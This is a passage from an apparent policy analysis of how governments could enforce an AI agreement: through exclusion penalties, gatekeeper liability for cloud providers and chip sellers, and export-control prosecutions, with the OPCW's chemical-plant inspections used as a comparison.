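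Sudden exclusions can weaken deterrence if they also hit companies that obey the rules. Kessler's bureau did not put the order through the multi-department review that ordinary licence applications receive. Suppose the hypothetical developer would lose $50 billion of business if the government excluded it for a violation, but had a 5% chance of the same loss even if it complied. Compliance would then cost it $2.5 billion on average, and the break-even detection probability would rise from 0.09 to about 0.14.

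### How often convicted companies fail

*Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) found that none of the listed companies convicted in American courts between 2001 and 2010 failed because of its conviction. After Andersen's collapse, many lawyers and officials had come to believe that a conviction, or even an indictment, could destroy almost any company, and this study was the first to check that systematically.

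An early version of the study covered 51 companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Thirty-six were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange, and 11 had merged on favourable terms. The other four had failed for reasons unrelated to their convictions.

None of the 51 companies failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Prosecutors may also have spared the companies most likely to collapse. Andersen was a partnership, so it would not have been in the sample. Markoff suggests that prosecutors ask whether a conviction would threaten a company's core business, as it did for Andersen, which could no longer work as an auditor. It would not for most companies, so a conviction alone frightens them less than one might expect from Andersen's collapse. A conviction would probably not threaten a frontier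 developer's core business either, unless national law made its right to train or sell models depend on its record.

Prosecutors often avoid the question by settling. In a deferred prosecution agreement, a company typically admits wrongdoing, pays, and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charge if it keeps its promises. Brandon Garrett collected more than 300 of these and similar agreements for his 2014 book *Too Big to Jail*. He found only 14 from before 2001, according to law professor Richard McAdams's review in The New Rambler, *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?* Garrett says a disproportionate share of these deals went to the largest public companies, according to the University of Virginia's *Law Professor's Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations*.

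KPMG, another large accounting firm, escaped Andersen's fate with a settlement of this kind in 2005. It paid $456 million for selling fraudulent tax shelters, accepted an outside monitor and closed its private tax practice. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 after letting Mexican drug cartels launder money through its accounts. The bank could have lost its American charter if convicted. Congressional staff later reported that senior Justice Department officials had rejected a recommendation to prosecute because they feared it would harm the financial system.

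McAdams thinks Garrett has not shown that prosecutors are too lenient, because nobody knows how much corporate crime there is and a company may pay more or accept stricter reforms to avoid a conviction. Alexander and Arlen argue in *Does Conviction Matter?* (2018) that many agencies remain free to exclude a company after a deferred prosecution, so they can choose to do so only where it makes sense. A conviction sometimes triggers exclusion automatically, which gives prosecutors a reason not to seek a conviction.

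### When the government needs the company

Governments would find a leading AI developer even harder to exclude than a bank if their armed forces, hospitals and tax offices depended on its models. A government that saw the developer as its main advantage over a rival state might not exclude it at all, and the developer would know this. The threat of exclusion is therefore least believable against the companies whose violations would be most dangerous.

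A government's dependence on a company matters less when there are substitutes. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that in March 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, the US Department of Defense declared the company a supply-chain risk, which could limit federal agencies' use of the models. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Neither its size nor its usefulness protected it from that decision or from the June order. This may be because officials could turn to OpenAI and Google, an option that a government with only one frontier developer would not have.

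A milder penalty can deter more if a government is more likely to impose it. Suppose permanent exclusion would cost the hypothetical developer $50 billion, but the government would impose it for only one in twenty discovered violations. The threat would then fail to deter the developer even if detection were certain. If the government would instead suspend the developer's newest models for a year for four in five discovered violations, a detection probability of 0.25 would be enough. A regulator could also ban only new models or new customers, so that hospitals could keep the systems they already used.

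Hamdani and Klement give another reason to avoid penalties that destroy a firm. Such penalties deter people less if they think their colleagues are offending. In their example, a law firm worth 160 has two equal partners, and an offence by either has a 90% chance of closing it. Each partner would lose 80 if the firm closed, so an offence carries an expected loss of 72. A partner who could gain 30 from an illegal tax opinion would therefore refrain if the other were honest. But if the other is also offending, the firm will probably close anyway, and a second offence adds only 7.2 to the expected loss. The partner would offend if they thought there was more than about a 65% chance that the other was offending.

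The example assumes that prosecutors cannot punish the partners personally and that the firm cannot police them. Hamdani and Klement make a similar argument about compliance departments. If a single offence by any employee can destroy a company, and the company cannot prevent them all, it gains little from preventing some. They prefer fines that courts can impose repeatedly, and would convict a firm only when wrongdoing was widespread. Their argument applies best to small forbidden experiments scattered across a large laboratory. It applies less well to a large training run, which a developer's leaders can be fairly sure of preventing because it needs their approval.

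### Powers over AI models

The European Commission has the strongest permanent power in a Western economy to exclude a frontier model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to the EU market. According to the text on its *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined. Providers also have procedural rights under an earlier EU regulation, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These normally include at least ten working days to respond, so the Commission would usually act more slowly than the Commerce Department did in June.

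The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By early December, the Commission had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model.

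The EU has banned several kinds of AI system since February 2025, including some that score people on their social behaviour. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has also covered systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National regulators have also used older laws against individual services. Italy's data-protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023, until the company changed how it informed users about their data. In 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

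A licensing system would go further by requiring developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed one to the US Senate in May 2023, under which an agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety rules. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a similar agency that September. Congress has enacted neither. China requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, which works much like a licence to release a model, though not to train one.

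Licences that expired every year could make the threat of exclusion more believable. Today a government has to decide to shut a developer down, and it can put off that decision indefinitely. If the licence expired, the developer would have to stop unless the regulator renewed it, so delay would hurt the developer. Officials might still renew the licence of a company they depended on. Critics of licensing also fear that it would protect large developers from new competitors, which would leave the government with fewer alternatives to them.

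### Moving to another country

A developer that expected to lose its licence might move abroad. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance tried something similar. It started in China in 2017, moved to Japan within months, then announced a move to Malta, and for years named no headquarters. But it kept serving American customers, which gave the United States jurisdiction over it. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to money-laundering and sanctions offences, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and promised to leave the American market. The moves probably delayed its punishment by several years, and the company survived.

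According to the European Commission, the EU's rules for AI models apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are, so moving would not help a developer that still wanted European customers. The developer could give up those customers, but the cost would depend on how many other countries also excluded it. The table splits the hypothetical developer's $50 billion of business between regions in assumed shares, with $5 billion in countries outside the agreement. The developer also loses its $5 billion gain if caught.

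| States that exclude the developer | Business it loses | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| The EU alone | $10 billion | 0.33 |
| The United States alone | $25 billion | 0.17 |
| The United States and the EU | $35 billion | 0.13 |
| All members of the agreement | $45 billion | 0.10 |

If only the United States excluded the developer, the developer could move abroad and sell to Americans through foreign resellers. If it won back $15 billion of its American sales this way, it would lose only $10 billion, and the break-even probability would double to 0.33. For joint exclusion to prevent this, members would also have to refuse the developer's models when another company sold them, treat a new company with the same owners, staff or model as the old one, and keep the developer from obtaining chips through a country outside the agreement.

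Development banks already act together to exclude corrupt contractors. Under a 2010 agreement, when the World Bank or one of four regional development banks bars a company for more than a year, the others generally bar it too. An AI agreement could use a similar rule, under which one member's finding against a developer would exclude it from every member's market unless another member objected within a fixed period. No government would then have to start a confrontation alone. But each member would be tempted to readmit a developer whose models its own companies wanted, and the first to do so could attract the developer's data centres and staff.

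Even complete exclusion would have little effect on a company that had enough money and chips, moved outside the agreement, and kept its forbidden model for its own research. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not have stopped such a project either, because it restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to train new ones.

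## Making cloud providers and chip sellers liable for their customers

A developer that gives up its foreign customers still has to buy or rent chips, so governments can punish the suppliers of a forbidden training run as well as the developer. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this gatekeeper liability, meaning liability for private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. A familiar example is the liability of auditors who approve false accounts.

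A gatekeeper usually gains much less from a violation than the violator does, so a smaller penalty can deter it. The hypothetical developer, facing a $1.2 billion fine and the loss of its $5 billion gain, had a break-even detection probability of 0.81. If a cloud provider earned $100 million in profit from renting out the chips for the same run, and faced the same fine and the loss of that profit, its break-even probability would be 100/(100 + 1,200), or about 0.08.

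### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman recommended gatekeeper liability only when four conditions hold. First, the penalties a government can realistically impose are too weak to deter the violators themselves. Second, gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse to serve violators. Third, gatekeepers can reliably prevent the misconduct, even when violators could turn to other suppliers. Fourth, the law can make gatekeepers detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

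Direct penalties are weakest against start-ups that cannot pay, foreign companies beyond a prosecutor's reach and developers that expect to win the race. For a rich developer that prosecutors can reach, raising the developer's own penalty may work better than making its suppliers liable. Tuch (2017) argues in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is hard to establish.

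Suppliers have little commercial reason to refuse a large order. Tuch notes that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and in AI the ties are often closer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A provider that owns part of a developer would share in the profits from a violation. Google also trains its own models in its own data centres, where no outside provider could refuse it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same duties for compute that a company supplies to itself, but the company would then be reporting on itself.

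Cloud providers can stop a violation more easily than chip sellers can, because a provider can suspend an account during a training run, while a seller loses control of its chips after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates account suspension as ready to use today, but notes that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries and that suspension doesn't affect developers with their own hardware.

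A violator can also look for the least careful supplier. Suppose ten providers could carry out a forbidden run, and each has an 80% chance of recognising and refusing a disguised customer. If they work separately, a customer who tries all ten has an 89% chance of finding one that accepts. If the first provider to refuse the customer warns the others, that chance falls to about 20%. How reliably gatekeepers can prevent a violation therefore depends heavily on whether they share information.

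### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what providers already record about their customers. A provider collects its customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses, although a determined customer can falsify much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers check the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model as thoroughly as banks check risky clients, which can include finding out who ultimately owns a company.

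A provider also knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it charges for them, so it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done on them. For example, a provider that billed a customer for 1,000 H100 chips over 30 days could tell, without looking at the customer's files, that the customer had enough computing power to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

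It is harder for a provider to identify the rough type of workload. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and produces regular traffic between them, while a service that answers users' questions exchanges much more data with the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise types of AI workload from such signals with 95% accuracy, but under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If one of 1,000 large workloads was forbidden and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the provider would have about 50 false alarms for each real violation.

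Cloud providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data, because they design their services to keep both private. This makes it easier for them to enforce a limit on computation than a ban on particular kinds of research. A provider could notice an oversized training run, but it could not tell whether a small experiment was testing one of the training methods that MIRI's draft restricts.

A customer might split a large run into smaller jobs to stay below the limit, much as money launderers split deposits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that providers could probably detect this if they verified identities, kept records of large jobs and reported them to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and that the developer wants to finish within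 about 18 months. They would consider their method successful if it made a cheating developer take at least three years, because other developers would have overtaken the cheater by then.

They base their case on reasoning about what providers can measure, not on a trial with real customers. They accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. They expect the method to fail if developers learn to train frontier models at separate sites that exchange almost no data. The regulator would also have to keep lowering its thresholds, because the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year.

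### Strict liability, negligence and a duty to report

Under strict liability, a provider pays whenever a customer uses its chips to break the agreement, however careful the provider was. Under a negligence rule, as in Shavell's model, the provider pays only if it failed to take the required care. Under a duty to report, it pays if it noticed, or should have noticed, something suspicious and didn't tell the authorities.

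Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide how much care was enough, but every unfamiliar customer becomes a risk to the provider. Suppose a provider thinks that one in 1,000 large customers is breaking the agreement, and that the authorities will discover half of these violations and fine it $1.2 billion for each one they discover. The expected fine is then $600,000 per large customer. The provider might pass that cost on to all of them, or turn away university laboratories and start-ups that it doesn't know.

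Strict liability can also discourage monitoring. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines companies' liability for their employees' crimes. A company that looks for wrongdoing may deter some of it, but it also produces evidence that prosecutors can use against it. If it pays the full penalty either way, it may prefer not to look. The paper therefore compares strict liability with rules that reduce the penalty for a company that runs a compliance programme or reports what it finds. A cloud provider would face the same choice about whether to look for violations by its customers.

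A negligence rule removes this problem if the regulator can specify what a careful provider does, such as checking who owns each large customer and comparing the customer's declared plans with its bills. But the provider may then do only what the regulator specifies and ignore other warning signs. Tuch says gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing.

The duty to report is less demanding for the provider. Tuch assesses a proposal by the legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, under which lawyers, bankers and other gatekeepers would report any suspicion about a client to a regulator and receive immunity in return. Because suspicion alone would require a report, gatekeepers would have to act early, before a profitable relationship had made them reluctant. But if courts interpret the immunity narrowly, a report could increase the gatekeeper's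 legal risk, because it proves that the gatekeeper saw a warning sign. A broad interpretation would let gatekeepers send a report and stop checking.

Tuch supports the proposal anyway, and also wants gatekeepers working on the same deal to share information, because each may know too little on its own to become suspicious. Seferis and Fist's method depends on cloud providers sharing information in the same way.

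### What banks' reports have achieved

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes applying banks' anti-money-laundering rules to cloud providers. Providers would have to identify customers above a compute threshold, log their usage, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of compute to unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the records.

Banks have worked under such rules for decades, with mixed results. Tuch says the rules have "proven effective", but the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. This low seizure rate does not prove that the rules fail, because nobody knows how much laundering they deter.

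American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks that want lighter reporting duties, surveyed 19 of them and found that investigators followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. That figure may understate how many reports are useful, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that sent it. Still, few agencies could carefully read thousands of new reports every day.

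The economist Előd Takáts explained in a 2011 paper how heavy fines can cause this. A bank that fails to report a crime risks a fine, while an unnecessary report costs it little, so higher fines lead it to report weaker suspicions. The authorities then struggle to find the important reports. After the United States raised the fines in 2001, banks filed many more reports while money-laundering prosecutions fell. The pattern fits his model, though prosecutors' priorities also changed after that year's terrorist attacks.

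The same incentive would apply to a cloud provider. Suppose each report costs the provider $1,000, and the authorities would discover half of all unreported violations and fine it $1 billion for each. It would save money by reporting any customer with more than a two-in-a-million chance of being a violator, which in practice means every customer. If the fine were $1 million, it would report only customers with more than a two-in-a-thousand chance. Takáts suggests lowering fines, or charging banks a fee for each report, to make them more selective.

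A compute inspectorate might avoid being flooded with reports because so few customers need frontier-scale clusters. If 500 customers were above the threshold, providers could report all of them and inspectors could still read every file. A threshold as low as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft would cover far more customers.

Large penalties have not made every bank careful. Even after HSBC agreed to a $1.9 billion settlement over similar failures, TD Bank left most of its American transactions out of its automated monitoring for years. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

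### Prosecutions over chips and design software

American export law already makes some AI suppliers liable for where their products go. The Commerce Department can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction for an unlicensed export, without proving fault. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful. If a seller ships servers to a customer in a permitted country and the customer sends them on to China, the seller's liability generally depends on what it knew or had reason to know.

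Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty. Between 2015 and 2020 it had sold about $45 million of design tools to a Chinese military university on the American trade blacklist, partly through a front company. Staff at its Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was and hid it from colleagues. Cadence paid about $141 million, including the money it had received. Even if every dollar of the sales was profit, a 32% chance of detection (45/141) would have been enough to make them unprofitable on average. But the penalty came ten years after the first sale and amounted to about 11 days of the company's revenue.

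Most of the chip cases concern middlemen. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through a front company named like an estate agency (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). On 8 December the Justice Department announced a larger investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. A Texas businessman, Haochun Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of chips that they exported or tried to export (Real America's Voice, *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*). In a related case, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

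The largest case involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The contractor, Willy Sun, has since pleaded guilty to charges including obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He had helped set out dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. Liaw denies the charges and was due to stand trial on 2 November, and the sales manager is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

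| Defendants | Goods | Penalty imposed or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | About $45 million of design tools | About $141 million and three years' probation |
| Hsu and his company | At least $160 million of chips | Up to 10 years in prison for Hsu; a fine of up to twice the gain for the company |
| Three people linked to Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Up to 20 years on the most serious charge |

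Actual sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

The US government has charged three people linked to Super Micro but not the company, which has dismissed or cut ties with all three and says the indictment has not affected its business. Shareholders are suing the company, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's government said in November that it was investigating the company and had received only limited cooperation, which Super Micro disputes.

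The government has also been inconsistent about whether China may buy the chips. On the day the government announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out. The H200 was one of the chips Hsu had smuggled. A seller that expects a ban to end soon may doubt that prosecutors will pursue old violations.

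### A rough estimate of a seller's risk

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times later reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025. If a chip inside a server costs $40,000, that is about 100,000 chips a year, reasonably close to the think tank's middle estimate.

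At the same price, the goods in the Super Micro and Hsu cases, plus a separate $300 million case in California that Tom's Hardware mentions, come to about 74,000 chips. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips a year in 2024 and 2025, the authorities have exposed about 26% of them. If smugglers moved 300,000 a year, the share is 12%. Without the Super Micro case, the 26% would fall to 4%.

A detection probability between 4% and 26% is therefore a plausible guess, but the evidence is very weak. The estimate depends mostly on one indictment, and prosecutors have not proved that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China. Some of the chips in the other cases never left the United States, and later prosecutions could raise the total. The figures also measure the share of chips exposed, which may differ from the risk to any one seller, since a careful seller with few shipments might face a much lower risk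 than a greedy one.

Under an AI agreement, the chance of detecting a violation in time would be even lower. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges. In less than a month in 2025, it diverted servers worth at least $510 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At the same assumed price, that would be nearly 13,000 chips, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit in a few days.

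The maximum fine would be large enough to deter some sellers even at these probabilities. A server maker that earns a 10% profit on a sale, and would lose that profit and pay twice the sale's value if caught, would break even at a detection probability of about 0.05. A chip designer with a 75% profit margin would break even at about 0.27. But if regulators imposed this penalty for only one in five of the violations they discovered, the server maker's break-even probability would rise to about 0.24, and even certain detection would not deter the chip designer.

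### Rules for cloud providers and chip tracking

A 2023 US executive order required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. An order from his first term also requires identity checks, which gives the department a separate basis for such rules.

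*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that as of July 2026 the export controls on chips did not directly regulate cloud access. A Chinese company that may not buy an advanced chip could therefore often rent one in another country. But an American provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a company based in China or certain other countries. The department can also set conditions on cloud access when it licenses chip exports.

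The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control cloud access the way it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it had not become law by July. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, and would make sellers tell the government if they learned that a chip was somewhere it was not supposed to be. Inspectors who could check a chip's location would have been harder to fool with dummy servers. An AI agreement would require making providers liable for oversized training runs by American customers, which neither bill would do.

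### Foreign states and their suppliers

Gatekeepers can also restrain governments, which prosecutors can't put on trial. A covert state project needs thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These companies have staff, assets and customers in countries that could enforce an agreement. Losing American parts stopped ZTE, and a refusal by any one of these companies would make a covert project slower and less likely to succeed.

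Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would let inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and halt production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to be feasible in the next few years.

But even a near-monopolist can be deceived. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million processor dies from TSMC, enough for about a million of its AI chips. TSMC had good reason to fear American penalties, but it did not discover the real customer in time.

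The method fails against a state with its own suppliers. Huawei designs AI chips and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them, though in smaller numbers and with older equipment than TSMC. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, although it had not yet produced working chips. Maruccia reports that after the smuggling arrests, Chinese authorities allegedly told technology companies to stop using foreign AI chips. If Beijing ordered a project that an agreement forbids, Huawei and SMIC would risk more by refusing than by being held liable in a foreign court.

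The United States would have a similar advantage. Nvidia and the largest cloud providers are American, and would probably supply a project that their government wanted. TSMC could in principle refuse, but Taiwan depends on American protection. Both countries also already have large numbers of chips, which suppliers could not take back if they stopped selling.

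## What inspections of the chemical industry have found

Thousands of chemical plants already report to an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and let its inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids its 193 members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It also covers private industry, because companies use some of the same chemicals to make plastics, inks and pesticides.

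### How the treaty reaches a plant

The Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists called schedules, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 covers poisons with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but aren't made in large commercial quantities. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers common industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was used to kill soldiers in the First World War.

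Another class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that might be able to make weapons although they handle nothing on the lists. It includes any plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

Each government collects the figures from its companies and must send the OPCW a declaration within 90 days of the end of the year. The OPCW then chooses sites to visit and checks whether the declaration is correct. British officials contact about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Companies, universities and individuals in Britain must by law supply the information and admit the inspectors. Anyone in Britain needs a licence to make, keep or use a Schedule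 1 chemical. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, and the country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total.

The Convention also requires its members to pass criminal laws that apply to people and companies on their territory, and to their own citizens abroad. Under the American law of 1998, someone who makes or keeps a chemical weapon can be imprisoned for any number of years, or executed if a person dies. The penalties for refusing an inspection are far lower. A company risks a civil fine of $25,000, before adjustment for inflation, and a manager who knowingly refuses risks a year in prison. Someone secretly making nerve agent would therefore do better to turn inspectors away than to let them find it, although a refusal would probably lead to a search warrant.

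The best-known prosecution under the law arose from a personal dispute, not from industry. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on the thumb. The Supreme Court overturned Bond's conviction in 2014 because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover such a local assault.

Many countries have no complete law of this kind. About three-fifths of the Convention's members had comprehensive legislation in the early 2020s. Among the 24 states invited to a UN conference on the Middle East, the OPCW counted 14 with comprehensive laws in 2025, five with partial laws and five with none. Two of the five with none had never joined the Convention.

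### A plant's chance of inspection

The newest full-year figures are for 2024 and come from OPCW (2025). The percentages and intervals in the table are calculated from that report's counts, assuming for the intervals that inspections continue at the 2024 rate.

| Class | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Yearly chance of inspection | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
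| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 37 years |
| Other production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 32 years |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 25 years |

Governments declared another 430 sites that are too small for routine inspection. The actual chance of inspection also varies within each class. For Schedule 3 and the other facilities, for example, the OPCW's random selection is less likely to pick a mixed plant (one that falls under more than one class) if inspectors have already visited it under another class.

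The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year until 2019. The number fell to about 80 in each of the first two years of the pandemic and has not fully recovered. In March 2026, Britain's representative, Rampling, called for a return to 241 in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. That would raise the overall chance that a site is inspected in a given year only from 3.9% to 4.8%.

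An inspection does not guarantee detection either. Schedule 3 plants and the other facilities get five days' notice, and a visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 inspections.

### Errors, late papers and no known diversion

Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, meaning doubts that the head of the OPCW has to raise with the government concerned, and then with the organisation's Executive Council if the government cannot settle them. Eleven inspections did leave issues that needed further attention. The OPCW did not say what these issues were, so some may have involved undeclared production. In 108 inspections, more than half of the total, the inspectors asked for more information in future declarations. Three teams arrived at plants that should not have been on the list. In Britain, all five inspections in 2025 ended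 without unresolved issues.

Governments often submit their declarations late. Of the 88 states with something to declare for 2023, 68 met the deadline (OPCW, 2025). The latest figures are no better, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states with declarable activities that reported by 31 March 2026. A late declaration may be the fault of an understaffed ministry rather than of any company.

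Trade records are worse. When one member exports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both governments report it, so the two figures should match. They differed for 567 of the 807 larger transfers in 2023, or 70%. Most of the differences probably come from bookkeeping, but they would make a real diversion easier to hide. Records are much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, which are traded far less often. Both governments had declared 28 of the 29 transfers.

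The OPCW's report on 2024 mentions no plant that diverted chemicals to weapons. By August 2025 the organisation had carried out 4,891 industry inspections. If none of them had ever exposed a diversion, that record would still be statistically consistent with about 0.06% of plants, or three of the 5,072, diverting chemicals in ways inspectors could detect. It would provide no evidence about a company that had never declared its plant.

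Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, bought ingredients through front companies, made sarin in its own building and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, but its routine inspections would not have covered the building anyway, because they cover only declared factories. Japan passed its law against chemical weapons within weeks of the attack.

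### Why companies supported the treaty

The chemical industry helped bring the Convention about. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997, even though its members would have to fill in the forms and receive the inspectors.

Chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. In the 1980s a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the press had reported European companies' sales to Iraq's weapons programme. Opposing a ban on chemical weapons would have made the industry's reputation worse, and no large company expected to make much money from them.

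Trade gave American companies a more direct reason to support the Convention. Members may not trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so the companies would have lost customers if the Senate had rejected it. The association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk. The same rule gives other governments a reason to join, and by September 2025 only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not. Members may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, and seven states reported such exports for 2023.

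Companies also helped write the rules. Officials and industry representatives from dozens of countries met in Canberra in 1989, and companies hosted trial inspections during the negotiations. The resulting treaty has an annex on confidentiality, and a plant can keep inspectors away from equipment unrelated to its declaration. The United States went further and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis.

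The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, shows how much those protections mattered. In the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspectors. American drug companies had as little interest in germ weapons as chemical companies had in nerve gas, but they opposed routine inspections, largely because they feared for their trade secrets. The US government rejected the protocol in 2001, partly because of the risk to trade secrets and partly because it doubted inspectors would catch cheats and wanted to protect its own biodefence work.

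### What Syria left out

States have a mixed record under the same treaty. Eight governments declared stocks of chemical weapons and destroyed all 72,304 declared tonnes, finishing in July 2023. This is a considerable achievement, but the total leaves out any weapons they did not declare.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. President Bashar al-Assad's government handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that none of the chemicals Syria had declared remained.

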